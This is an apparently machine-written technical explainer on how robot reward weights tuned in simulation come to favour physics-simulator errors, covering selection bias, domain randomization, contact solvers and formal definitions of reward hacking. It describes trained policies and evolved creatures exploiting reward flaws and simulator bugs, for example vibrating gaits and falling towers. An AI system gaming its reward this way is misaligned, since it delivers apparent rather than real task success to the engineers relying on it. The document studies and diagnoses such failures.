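# Robot reward weights tuned in simulation that exploit physics errors and fail on hardware

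## Weighted robot rewards and simulated physics: the background

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller picks an action, the training program returns a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the controller so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. Roboticists call the trained controller a policy, and it maps sensor readings to motor commands. Real robots are slow to experiment with and easy to break, so engineers usually train the policy in a physics simulator and then copy it onto the robot. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), describes simulators that run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors.

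A policy that runs well in simulation can make a robot fall on its first real step when copied to the physical robot. One possible cause is that the simulated motion depended on an error in the simulated physics.

### A quadruped and its reward

The Unitree Go1, for example, is a small four-legged robot with twelve motorised joints. Its policy reads the joint angles, the joint speeds, the direction of gravity relative to the body and a short history of these measurements. It outputs a target angle for each joint. The task is to walk forward at 2 metres per second.

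Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, used this robot to compare rewards written by a language model with a reward written by people, and they printed the human-written one in full. Like most such rewards it is a weighted sum,

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ,

where each rᵢ measures one feature of the motion at the current instant and each wᵢ, the reward weight, sets how much that feature counts.

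| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | exp(−(speed error)²/0.25) | 0.02 |
| Turning speed | exp(−(turning error)²/0.25) | 0.01 |
| Vertical speed | squared speed up or down | −0.04 |
| Roll and pitch | squared rate of tipping | −0.001 |
| Body height | squared distance from the target height | −0.6 |
| Body tilt | squared horizontal part of the gravity reading | −0.1 |
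| Collision | 1 when a collision occurs | −0.02 |
| Joint limits | distance past the allowed angles | −0.2 |
| Torque | squared motor torques | −0.000002 |
| Joint acceleration | squared accelerations | −0.000000005 |
| Action rate | squared change from the last command | −0.0002 |
| Foot airtime | time a foot spent in the air, counted when it lands | 0.02 |

The first two rows are task terms, which reward the goal itself. The nine negative rows are penalty terms, which subtract reward for unwanted motion. Foot airtime falls between the two because it adds reward, but for a style of stepping rather than for the goal.

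The weights look very unequal mainly because the quantities have different units and sizes. An example with invented torques shows how they trade off. At 1.5 m/s the speed error is 0.5, so the speed term is 0.02 × e⁻¹, or about 0.0074 per step; at 2 m/s it is 0.02. If the robot can reach 2 m/s only by doubling the torque in all twelve joints from 10 to 20 newton-metres, the torque penalty rises from 0.0024 to 0.0096. The faster gait gains 0.0126 in speed reward and loses 0.0072 to the added torque penalty, so it scores higher overall. Doubling the torque weight would raise that loss to 0.0144, and the gentler gait would score higher.

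The 0.25 inside the exponential is also tuned. When the target is 2 m/s, a robot standing still has a speed error of 2 m/s, so its speed term is 0.02 × e⁻¹⁶, or about two billionths. Moving forward slightly barely changes that, so the learning algorithm gets almost no signal to learn from. The human-written setup avoids this by commanding low speeds first and raising them during training. When Ma and colleagues removed that schedule and fixed the target at 2 m/s, training made little progress.

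The learning algorithm maximizes the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards slightly discounted. A short stumble can therefore raise the return if it sets up a faster stride, and so can an early fall that ends the episode if every remaining step would have earned a negative reward.

### Tuning the weights

Engineers set these weights by trial and error rather than deriving them from first principles. Kyle Morgenstein of the University of Texas at Austin called reward tuning "an art and not a science" in a webinar on getting policies to work on hardware. The engineer picks some weights, trains a policy, watches the simulated robot move, decides what looks wrong, changes a weight and trains again. If the legs chatter, the engineer raises the action-rate penalty. If the robot then creeps along or stands still, the penalty was too heavy and the engineer lowers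 it.

As a rule, Morgenstein gives task terms large positive weights, so that they shape most of the behaviour first, and gives penalties much smaller ones. The total reward levels off once the policy has learned the task, but he then trains for two to five times longer than seems necessary because the small penalties take that long to smooth the motion. He runs 20,000 to 30,000 iterations with about 4,000 simulated robots in parallel. He also tries to choose terms he can adjust independently, though he acknowledges that the robot's dynamics couple them.

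Ma and colleagues used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to run the loop. In one round from their log, the task was to balance the Go1 on a yoga ball. GPT-4 proposed a reward with weight 1 on body height, 1 on keeping the feet near the top of the ball and 0.1 on smooth commands. The task score counts the time steps the robot stays up, and the policy averaged 115 over the training run. GPT-4 then raised the smoothness weight to 0.5, doubled the height term and gave it a gentler slope. After retraining, the average was 407.

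Both of those scores came from the simulator, as does everything else in the tuning loop until someone runs the robot. In Ma and colleagues' notation, the engineer wants a high task score F in the real environment M*, but during tuning can compute F only in the simulated environment M. An engineer who chooses weights by the simulated score, or by eye from simulated video, is implicitly treating M as if it were M*.

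### What the simulator computes

A simulator advances the world in small increments called time steps, typically a few thousandths of a second. In outline, each one goes like this:

1. **Motor torques.** A low-level controller turns the policy's target angles into torques. On the simulated Go1, it multiplies the distance to the target angle by 20 and subtracts 0.5 times the joint speed, so a joint 0.1 radians from its target gets a torque of 2 newton-metres if it is at rest. Policies usually issue new targets only about 50 times a second, so several time steps share one command.
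2. **Collision detection.** The program compares the shapes in the scene and lists the pairs that touch or overlap.
3. **Contact forces.** The contact solver, the part of the simulator that handles touching bodies, computes the forces that push them apart and the friction that resists sliding.
4. **New positions.** From the total forces the program works out accelerations, and from these the velocities and positions at the end of the step.

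A simulator models friction with a coefficient, the ratio of the largest sideways force a contact can resist to the force pressing the surfaces together. With a coefficient of 0.5, a foot that presses down with 100 newtons starts to slide once the sideways push exceeds 50 newtons.

The simulator checks for contact only at each time step. A foot coming down at 1 m/s moves 5 millimetres in a 5-millisecond time step, so it can be above the floor at one check and almost 5 millimetres inside it at the next. This overlap between bodies that should be solid is called penetration. The contact solver then pushes the foot out with a force that has no exact counterpart in a real floor. Behaviour like this, which comes from the simulator's approximations and which no real robot shows, is called a physics artifact. Shorter time steps generally make the simulation more accurate but also slower, and training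 needs an enormous number of steps.

Aljalbout and colleagues see contact as one of the main sources of error. Real surfaces deform, and their friction changes with sliding speed. To run fast, simulators replace this behavior with contact at single points, simplified friction rules, or springs and dampers. According to the survey, these simplifications can cause problems such as spurious internal forces, unstable grasps and unrealistic motion.

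A simulator with the right equations can still have the wrong values for mass, friction or motor strength, and some of these quantities are hard to measure or drift as parts wear. There are two standard remedies. System identification fits the simulator's parameters to measurements from the real robot. Domain randomization trains the policy in many simulated worlds with randomly drawn parameters, in the hope that a policy that copes with all of them will cope with the real one. In one configuration that GPT-4 wrote for the Go1, the friction coefficient varied between 0.5 and 5 and motor strength between 0.75 and 1.75 times its normal value. The ranges chosen also affect which reward weights work.

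None of this makes the simulator exact, but a policy can work on hardware without an exact simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues use "reality gap" for the difference between the simulated and real environments, and "performance gap" for the difference in a given policy's return between the two. The performance gap is a measure of what roboticists commonly call the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a policy's behaviour in simulation and on hardware. A large reality gap can occur with a harmless performance gap. For example, the simulator modelled the yoga ball as a rigid sphere, though the real one is hollow and bouncy. The trained Go1 still stayed on for an average of 10.7 seconds in simulation and 15.4 in the laboratory, where a horizontal strap kept it within a safe area. Ma and colleagues attribute the shorter simulated time to the random disturbances they had added in simulation.

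The survey warns that policies can do very well in simulation "simply by abusing modeling inaccuracies and simulator-specific corner cases". A physics exploit is a policy's reliance on a physics artifact to gain reward.

### Two faults that look alike

A badly designed reward can produce absurd motion in a simulator even when the physics is accurate. Morgenstein gives a common example in which the penalties outweigh the task terms, so the robot receives −0.01 at every step. An episode of 1,000 steps then totals −10, while falling after 20 steps ends the episode at −0.2. The policy therefore learns to fall immediately, as it would in a perfect simulator or on a real robot. Morgenstein recommends adding a constant bonus for staying upright, large enough to keep the total reward positive.

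The other fault occurs when a reward would have been adequate under true physics, but the motion that scores highest in the simulator depends on an artifact. The two faults can be hard to tell apart on video, because in both cases the robot earns a high reward while doing something silly. The test is whether the same policy would still earn its reward under perfect physics, which no simulator has. If it would, the reward is at fault; if the reward would collapse because an artifact was gone, the policy was exploiting an error in the simulator.

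Reward errors and physics errors need different repairs. More accurate physics will not fix a reward that favours falling over. A new weight may well suppress a physics exploit by penalizing the motion heavily enough, but the error stays in the simulator, where later policies can exploit it.

### Evolved creatures

Both faults appeared in simulated creatures long before anyone trained quadrupeds this way. Karl Sims (1994) showed animals built from blocks and evolved in simulation in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*. A computer scored each creature in a population of several hundred on a task such as swimming or walking, then copied the best with random changes to make the next generation. This score, called fitness, corresponds to the return in reinforcement learning. Sims also released outtakes of what he called cheating.

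Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) later collected first-hand accounts of such episodes in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which Sims co-authored. They group most of the failures under "misspecified fitness functions" and "unintended debugging", which correspond closely to the two faults.

Sims's land creatures are an example of the first kind. He scored them on average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping they would use limbs or crawl like snakes. Instead, he got tall, rigid towers that toppled over, some of them adding a somersault to travel further. A falling tower does move fast, so this was not a physics error. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

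When Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump, he first scored them by the highest point their centre of gravity reached, and some grew into tall towers and stood there. He then scored how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. A creature with a heavy head on a long pole exploited this score too, by kicking off and toppling head-first so that its foot swung up into the air.

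Swimming speed was a reasonable thing to reward, but the swimmers exploited errors in Sims's early simulator. It used the Euler method, the simplest way to compute motion step by step, which assumes that the current rate of change holds for the whole time step. That is good enough for slow movement, but when a small body part twitches fast, the errors add up. Here they created energy from nothing, which drove the creatures through the water at impossible speeds. The jumpers exploited a bug in the collision code that threw the whole creature into the air when two body corners knocked together in a certain way. Sims repaired the simulator in both cases.

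In a later case, Nick Cheney's simulator for soft robots saved computing time by using a longer time step for creatures with fewer cells. Selection favoured creatures with only a few cells. At the resulting long time step, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the program detected the collision. The correcting force then pushed them upwards, and they vibrated across the floor on energy that no real floor would supply. The fix was to increase damping at ground contact, raise the minimum body size and use a new rule for the time step.

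These accounts are good evidence about cause, because in each one somebody found the error and changed it. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection is poor evidence of how often such errors are exploited. No one had to make these creatures work on a real floor.

### Failures that mix the two

The categories in that collection overlap. In one story, a program searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms placed every atom at the same point in space. Lehman and colleagues file this under misspecified fitness. But the fitness was the atoms' energy as calculated by a physics model, and that model failed in a case its makers had not considered, so the failure can equally be described as a physics error.

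Many real robot failures involve both a flawed reward and an inaccurate simulator. A missing penalty widens the range of motions that score well, and some of those motions may work only in the simulator. Ma and colleagues report what looks like such a case. They had GPT-4 write a walking reward for the Go1 without any instruction about safety. The reward had a speed term and penalties of 0.25 each on changes in the commands and on body rotation, but nothing on torque, height or posture. The simulated robot reached 1.83 m/s, with three feet and a hip dragging along the ground. The real robot fell face-first at the starting line. A reward written with the safety instruction produced a policy that was slightly slower in simulation, at 1.70 m/s, but reached 1.21 m/s on hardware. Neither policy was trained with domain randomization, so the change of reward accounts for the difference.

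Ma and colleagues blame the reward, whose one generic smoothing term did not rule out an awkward gait, but they also describe the behaviour as exploiting the simulation. Both can be true, since a poor reward alone cannot explain why the gait stopped working on the real robot. A dragging hip might depend on false contact forces or on a friction value that didn't match that floor, or the trouble might lie in the motors rather than in contact. Ma and colleagues did not trace the fall to any one of these causes, which would require running the same policy again with one part of the simulated physics changed at a time.

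## Why choosing weights in simulation favours simulator errors

Engineers can train policies that rely on simulator errors without meaning to, because tuning selects for simulated performance twice. An error that raises a policy's simulated score makes that policy more likely to be selected both times.

### Two nested selections

The inner selection is the training run. For given reward weights w, the learning algorithm looks for the policy π with the highest simulated return, J(π, w). Call the winner π(w):

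π(w) = the π that maximizes J(π, w).

The outer selection is the tuning. The engineer repeats the training run for several weight settings, compares the simulated results and keeps the best. Let S(π) be the simulated task score, such as average walking speed, or simply the engineer's opinion of the simulated motion. The weights that survive are

ŵ = the w that maximizes S(π(w)).

The score on hardware, H(π), is a separate function and appears in neither line. The two scores differ by the simulator's error for that policy:

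S(π) = H(π) + e(π).

A positive e(π) means the policy performs better in simulation than on hardware. Both selections favour a high simulated result, which can come from good motion or from a large positive error.

The outer loop is common practice. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight research teams who described their process wrote a linear reward, then changed its weights or terms by trial and error until the policy satisfied them. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares programs that use a language model to write and revise the reward. In one run, the model wrote eight rewards for a simulated button-pressing task, and the program trained a policy on each. The policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. The program kept the reward that produced the best policy and had the model revise it. Later rounds in such programs mainly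 adjust the reward's coefficients.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts designing rewards in a controlled study and found some direct evidence that this process fits a reward too closely to the conditions in which it is tuned.

### The optimistic bias

Suppose the engineer compares n candidates, and the simulated score Xₖ of candidate k is off by some random amount. The largest of the scores is at least as large as any particular one of them, Xⱼ. The same must hold for the averages, so E[max Xₖ] ≥ E[Xⱼ] for every j, and therefore

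E[max Xₖ] ≥ max E[Xₖ].

If each score is right on average, the right-hand side is the true score of the best candidate. The winning score is then too high on average, unless the same candidate has the highest score, or ties for it, every time.

For example, an engineer might simulate 20 weight settings that would all give a walking speed of 1.0 m/s on hardware, then choose the fastest. If the simulator's speed errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, the chosen setting will probably look faster than it is. The largest of 20 standard normal draws averages 1.87, so its simulated speed averages about 1.0 + 0.2 × 1.87 = 1.37 m/s, which is 0.37 m/s too high. The average overestimate would be about 0.23 m/s with five settings and 0.50 m/s with a hundred.

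All 20 settings are equally good here, so the engineer is disappointed but has lost nothing by the choice. If one setting truly reaches 1.1 m/s and another 1.0 m/s, the same errors make the engineer pick the slower one about 36% of the time. *The Open Ant* (2026), which presents a robot platform for reinforcement learning research, notes that the best of many simulated policies is hard to find if simulation and hardware do not agree. For a comparison with hardware, the researchers chose ten policies with simulated speeds spread evenly from 13 to 23 cm/s, the fastest they had seen.

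It is unrealistic to assume independent errors, because all 20 policies come from the same simulator. An error they all share shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect which policy wins. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the part that differs between settings has half the spread, and selection adds about 0.19 m/s instead of 0.37. The shared error remains, though, and may inflate all 20 scores.

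### Simulation optimization bias

*Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment* (Muratore, Treede and colleagues, 2018) applies this reasoning to the training run itself. Its algorithm, SPOTA, is a form of domain randomization. J(θ) is the expected return of a policy with parameters θ over the whole distribution of physics parameters. Training can use only a finite number n of simulators, so it maximizes the average return over those n, Ĵₙ(θ). A policy may therefore score well because of quirks in the particular simulators drawn.

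For a candidate policy θ꜀, Muratore and colleagues define the simulation optimization bias as

G(θ꜀) = max J(θ) − J(θ꜀),

where the maximum runs over all policies. G is the return that the candidate gives up, across the whole distribution, compared with the best possible policy. It is never negative. Nobody can compute it exactly, so they estimate it on n fresh simulators:

Ĝₙ(θ꜀) = max Ĵₙ(θ) − Ĵₙ(θ꜀).

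The optimistic bias is useful here because it makes the estimate overstate G on average, so the estimate is a cautious basis for deciding when to stop training. The first term is too high on average because it is a maximum of noisy averages. The second term has no such bias if the candidate was trained on other simulators. The overstatement shrinks as n grows.

SPOTA turns this into a procedure:

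1. Train a candidate policy on a set of random simulators.
2. Make several copies of the candidate and train each one further on its own fresh set of simulators. These copies are the reference policies.
3. Run the candidate and each reference policy in the simulators on which that reference trained, with the same starting states and sensor noise. Record how much more the reference earns, and count negative differences as zero.
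4. Resample the recorded differences to get an upper confidence bound on their average. Stop if the bound is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise start again with more simulators.

Each reference policy has an advantage because it is compared with the candidate in the simulators the reference policy trained in. If the reference policy still barely beats the candidate, the candidate probably doesn't depend much on its own particular training simulators. Muratore and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that balances a ball on a plate, and moved policies between two physics engines, Vortex and Bullet.

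The bound covers only differences among the simulators in the distribution. If they all use the same contact solver, an artifact of that solver can raise the candidate's score and the reference scores alike, so the difference between them will not reveal it. Karnan, Desai and colleagues (2020) put this in statistical terms in *Reinforced Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*: fitting a simulator to real data corrects its bias, whereas methods that make a policy robust to variation correct only for the simulator's variance. SPOTA also takes the reward as given, so if an engineer runs it for 20 weight settings and keeps the best result, the bound does not account for the selection among those results.

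### Searching for errors instead of sampling them

In the example with 20 settings, chance decides which candidate gets a favourable error. Training makes the problem worse because the learning algorithm changes the policy in whatever direction raises the simulated return. If increasing the error is easier than improving the real motion, training increases the error. If errors are normally distributed, one at least five standard deviations above the mean turns up about once in 3.5 million random draws. But a single training run may find a motion with such an error if one exists and a series of small changes leads to it, each raising the return.

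A policy can also exploit a simulator error repeatedly. Suppose a fault in the contact calculation shifts the robot forward by 2 mm whenever a foot lands at a certain angle. A gait that lands a foot at that angle once a second by chance gains 2 mm/s. A policy that issues 50 commands a second might learn to do so 25 times a second, which gains 50 mm/s.

More effective optimization can bring out such behaviour suddenly. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites work on Half-Cheetah, a standard simulated running task that researchers had already studied widely. In that work, a new cartwheeling motion outperformed all earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

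Training favours policies that exploit simulator errors, so a simulator's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether its policies will work. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained policies in 33 simulators of the ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Each simulator was a neural network that predicted the robot's next state from its recent states and commands. Singh then tested the policies on a separate model of the robot in MuJoCo, a conventional physics simulator. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of a published network on data from the MuJoCo model. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, yet 13 produced policies that failed. Every network trained from scratch produced policies that fell or stood still.

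One likely reason is that these accuracy figures come from recorded motion, while a policy in training tries many other motions. The recording published with the original network contains 200 seconds of walking and no falls for a network to learn from. The comparison with ordinary simulators is loose, since a neural network makes different mistakes from a contact solver. Singh also studied only one robot, on flat ground and without hardware tests.

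### How the error sets the right weight

The next example has two gaits and one penalty, with invented numbers. An honest gait walks at 1.0 m/s with an effort of 2, both in simulation and on hardware. A vibrating gait has an effort of 10. It reaches 1.3 m/s in simulation because of a contact artifact, but on hardware it doesn't move at all. The reward is

speed − λ × effort,

where λ is the penalty weight. In simulation the honest gait earns 1.0 − 2λ and the vibrating gait earns 1.3 − 10λ. The vibrating gait wins if 0.3 is more than 8λ, which means whenever λ is below 0.0375.

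If a stronger artifact gives the vibrating gait a simulated speed of 1.6 m/s, that gait wins whenever 8λ is less than 0.6. The threshold for λ therefore doubles to 0.075.

| λ | Honest gait | Vibrating gait at 1.3 m/s | Vibrating gait at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The right weight therefore depends on the size of the simulator's error. A λ of 0.05 is large enough for the weaker artifact but too small for the stronger one, although the robot, the task and the gait that does not exploit the artifact are the same. An engineer who copies a weight from another project may get one that suited a different simulator.

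On hardware, the honest gait earns a reward of 1.0 − 2λ and the vibrating gait earns −10λ, so the honest gait wins even without a penalty. The reward needs the penalty only because of the simulator error. But an engineer who chooses λ by simulated speed will keep a value that is too small, because the robot reaches 1.3 m/s in simulation when λ is below the threshold and 1.0 m/s when it is above.

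In general, the threshold for λ is the extra simulated speed divided by the extra effort. An effort penalty therefore works poorly against an exploit that takes little extra effort. If the vibrating gait had an effort of 3 rather than 10, λ would have to exceed 0.3 instead of 0.0375.

λ also has an upper limit. Standing still earns zero if it takes no effort, and the honest gait earns less than zero once λ passes 0.5. If an artifact let the vibrating gait reach 5 m/s in simulation, the lower threshold would also rise to 0.5. No value of λ would then make the honest gait score highest, and the engineer would have to change the simulator or add another reward term.

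### What an engineer can see on video

An engineer who watches the simulated robot would probably notice a gait that vibrates on the spot at an effort of 10. They would be less likely to notice that an ordinary-looking walk gets 0.1 of its 1.1 m/s from a false push at each footfall. Video at 30 frames a second shows one image every 33 milliseconds, or every six or seven simulator time steps of 5 milliseconds, so a false contact force that lasts one time step can start and end between two frames. A foot that sinks a few millimetres into the floor is also hard to see, and forces are invisible unless someone plots them.

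In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched videos of trained policies and rated whether the robot had completed its task. Their ratings correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark's own scores on Meta-World, a set of tasks such as pushing objects and opening drawers. The correlation fell to 0.36 on simulated care tasks and 0.26 on humanoid tasks. The researchers point out that success in these harder tasks depends on details that are hard to judge by eye, such as contact force or the forward speed of an awkward gait. One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward even though it at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

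The raters easily spotted very odd motion. Nine learned humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The study gives limited evidence about exploits because it had only two raters and nobody was looking specifically for physics artifacts. It does suggest that people judge posture from video much better than they judge force.

Visual inspection also changes which exploits get selected. The engineer rejects policies that look wrong, then picks the highest-scoring one that remains. This choice still favours policies that exploit simulator errors, but only if they look like good walking.

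### When the simulated winner also works on hardware

The argument describes a tendency, and plenty of policies chosen in simulation work well on real robots. A short derivation shows what has to be true for that. Let π̂ be the policy that the engineer keeps and π* the one, among the same trained candidates, that would do best on hardware. Since π̂ won in simulation, S(π̂) ≥ S(π*). Writing each simulated score as the hardware score plus the error gives

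H(π*) − H(π̂) ≤ e(π̂) − e(π*).

The left side is the performance the engineer loses by choosing in simulation. It can't exceed the difference between the simulator's error for the chosen policy and its error for the best real policy. Even large errors on other motions don't add to this loss, so the physics only needs to be accurate near the motions that could rank first.

*ConCent* (2026) describes a way to keep training in such a region for tasks in which a robot handles objects. It starts from one demonstration on the real robot and adjusts the simulated contact shapes until the simulator reproduces the object's motion. Replaying the demonstration then gives the sequence of contacts. Training rewards the policy for following that sequence, which is meant to stop it from exploiting contacts that never happen in reality. This also limits the policy's ability to find a better solution than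 the demonstrated one.

The inequality also shows that the possible loss grows when the simulator underrates the best real policy, because e(π*) is then negative. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) reports tests of more than ten robot-control models in which the simulator often threw an object out after the robot had placed it correctly. The benchmark counted each of these episodes as a policy failure. Selection by simulated score tends to keep policies that simulator errors overrate and drop those they underrate.

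In other tasks, the best simulated solution uses no artifact, even if the simulator contains one. If the contact fault gave the vibrating gait only 0.9 m/s in simulation, the gait that doesn't exploit the fault would earn a higher reward at every λ, including zero. An artifact that would increase the reward may also go unused because no series of small improvements leads to it.

### Reward hacking under two sets of physics

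Researchers speak of reward hacking when optimizing an imperfect reward leads to poor performance by the true one. Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. It takes two reward functions, a set of policies and one environment. If J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards, the pair is hackable when the set contains policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

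Switching from one policy to another can raise the return under the robot's reward while lowering the return under what its owner values. For example, suppose a household robot cleans three rooms that its owner values equally, but its reward counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one.

Hackability is very hard to avoid. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set includes all stochastic policies, meaning those that may choose actions at random, two non-constant rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same way. A weighted robot reward and the engineer's task score will rarely agree that completely. Morgenstein's robot that learns to fall at once fits the definition well, because falling earns a higher weighted reward than walking, the engineer prefers walking,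 and the physics is the same for both.

A physics exploit is a different case, because the definition keeps the environment fixed, including the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. In Karnan and colleagues' version of the sim-to-real problem, the simulator and the real robot share one reward function and differ only in the probabilities of the next state. The vibrating gait fits this description, since its reward is speed minus λ times effort in both places. A reward compared with itself under one set of physics ranks every policy identically, so it counts as unhackable. But optimizing that reward in the simulator can still produce a gait that goes nowhere on hardware.

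A matching condition for physics exploits would compare one reward in two environments, requiring that π′ earn more than π in simulation and less on hardware. With λ at 0.02, the honest gait earns 0.96 in both. The vibrating gait earns 1.10 in simulation and −0.20 on hardware, so the pair meets the condition. The theorem does not automatically carry over, because its proof relies on how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, and these frequencies differ between simulation and hardware even for the same policy.

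Hackability also means only that a harmful switch exists, and training may never make it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition, in which reward hacking occurs when the optimized policy earns less true reward than a chosen base policy, such as typical human driving. For a walking robot, the base could be the controller it already uses. The vibrating gait, which moves at 0 m/s on hardware, would then count as a failure compared with any controller that walks. To apply this definition to physics exploits, the engineer would have to measure the true reward on the robot, because the definition covers differences in reward but not in physics.

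*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses changes of environment by treating a designed reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations considered during design. In a new situation, such as unfamiliar terrain, the method infers what the true goal might be and plans cautiously. A tuned λ is then evidence of what the engineer wanted in the simulator. But the method plans new behaviour for the new environment, whereas the walking robot runs a policy it learned in simulation. Even if the engineer's goal were known perfectly, that policy would still rely on a force that the real floor does not supply.

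## How simulated contact produces forces that real contact does not

A real floor pushes back on a foot because atoms repel each other when pressed close together. Robot simulators do not compute that repulsion. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026) describes practical contact models as "phenomenological", meaning that they reproduce how contacts behave without modeling the underlying mechanism. Although the rules of contact are short to write down, solving them together is slow, and many artifacts come from the shortcuts simulators use to speed this up.

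### Finding the overlap

Collision detection computes the signed distance between nearby shapes. A positive distance is a gap, zero means the shapes touch, and a negative distance is the depth of penetration.

Standard collision-detection algorithms need convex shapes, which have no hollows. MuJoCo therefore replaces a hollow mesh with its convex hull, the smallest convex shape that encloses it, unless the user splits the mesh into convex parts. NVIDIA's *Known Physics Limitations* lists a limit of 64 vertices and faces for hulls on its graphics processors, which can make them fit the original shape poorly. If a foot has an arched sole, its hull fills in the arch, so the simulated ground can push there even though the real foot touches nothing at that point.

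### The rules of contact

*Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) sets out three rules for rigid bodies and compares how the common engines depart from them. The researchers reimplemented the solvers in a single program so that other differences between the engines would not affect the comparison.

The non-penetration rule concerns the normal force fₙ, which acts at right angles to the surface, and the speed vₙ at which the touching surfaces separate:

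fₙ ≥ 0, vₙ ≥ 0 and fₙ × vₙ = 0.

The floor can push on the foot but not pull it, the foot cannot move further into the floor, and the push ends once the foot is moving away. Coulomb's law limits the friction force fₜ to μfₙ, where μ is the friction coefficient and fₙ is the floor's push. The permitted contact forces, drawn as arrows from the contact point, fill a cone. Under the last rule, maximum dissipation, friction on a sliding foot removes energy as fast as Coulomb's law allows, so it has size μfₙ and points opposite to the motion.

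Whether a contact sticks, slides or lifts off depends on the velocities at the end of the time step. Those velocities depend on the contact forces, which the engine hasn't computed yet. The feet also affect one another through the robot's body, so the engine has to solve for all the contact forces together. More than one set of forces may be valid. For example, a standing quadruped stays equally still whether its feet press outward against the floor gently or hard, as long as the sideways forces cancel.

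Most engines relax at least one rule to get an easier problem. Le Lidec and colleagues sort the results into four contact models:

| Contact model | Push ends when the foot leaves | Same friction limit in every direction | Friction directly opposes sliding | Engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear complementarity | Yes | No | No | PhysX, Bullet, ODE, DART |
| Cone complementarity | No | Yes | Yes | MuJoCo, Drake |
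| RaiSim's model | Yes | Yes | No | RaiSim |
| Nonlinear complementarity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some research simulators |

In the cone complementarity model, the floor can push on a sliding foot that is already moving away from it. The foot then slides at a small height above the ground, equal to the time step times the friction coefficient μ times the sliding speed. At 1 m/s with a μ of 0.5 and a 5-millisecond step, that height is 2.5 mm. When Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a cube sliding across a plane with this model, the cube began to bounce.

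MuJoCo's *Computation*, the documentation chapter on its underlying mathematics, disputes that a contact force on a separating body is an error. Real materials deform, and a soft surface that is springing back does push on a body that is already leaving. The chapter presents the hard and soft models as different approximations to reality. That defence is fair for a rubber foot whose softness someone has measured, but weaker when the softness is a default value. The hovering height also depends on the time step, which is not a property of any material.

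The strict rules are also approximate. *Fundamental Limitations in Performance and Interpretability of Common Planar Rigid-Body Contact Models* (Fazeli, Zapolsky and colleagues, 2017) fitted six common models to measured impacts. After fitting, the models' accuracy was still limited, and their parameters were hard to interpret physically.

### MuJoCo's springs and PhysX's impulses

MuJoCo treats a contact as a soft constraint. For each one it computes a reference acceleration, the motion that a damped spring would produce:

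a_ref = −b × v − k × r,

where r is the signed distance, v is its rate of change, and b and k set the damping and stiffness. The solver then looks for forces that bring the actual acceleration a close to a_ref. How close depends on a softness parameter R, through the relation a = a_ref − R × f. With R at zero the contact would be perfectly hard, and MuJoCo does not allow that. Users set R indirectly through a number called the impedance, which lies strictly between 0 and 1 and makes the contact harder as it approaches 1.

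PhysX, NVIDIA's physics engine, runs the simulations in Isaac Gym and Isaac Lab, two NVIDIA tools for training robots in parallel. NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Dynamics* explains that PhysX handles contact by changing velocities. Its solver calculates the impulse (force multiplied by time) needed to stop two bodies approaching each other. If they already overlap, it adds outward velocity to separate them.

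In MuJoCo, a robot's resting foot normally sinks slightly into the ground, which pushes back somewhat like a spring, while PhysX corrects overlap between the foot and the ground after it occurs. An artifact can therefore be large in one engine and small in the other.

### A foot on a spring

The mechanism is easiest to see in a simpler contact model, the penalty spring. It applies no force until two shapes overlap, then pushes them apart with a force equal to its stiffness times the depth of the overlap.

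Suppose a 1 kg foot meets the floor at 1 m/s, the stiffness is 100,000 N/m, and there is no gravity or damping. In each time step the program updates the velocity from the current force and then moves the foot at the new velocity. With a 5-millisecond step, and the foot exactly at the surface at the first check, the calculation goes as follows:

| Time | Position at the check | Force | New velocity |
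|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | At the surface | 0 N | 1 m/s down |
| 5 ms | 5 mm deep | 500 N | 1.5 m/s up |
| 10 ms | 2.5 mm clear | 0 N | 1.5 m/s up |

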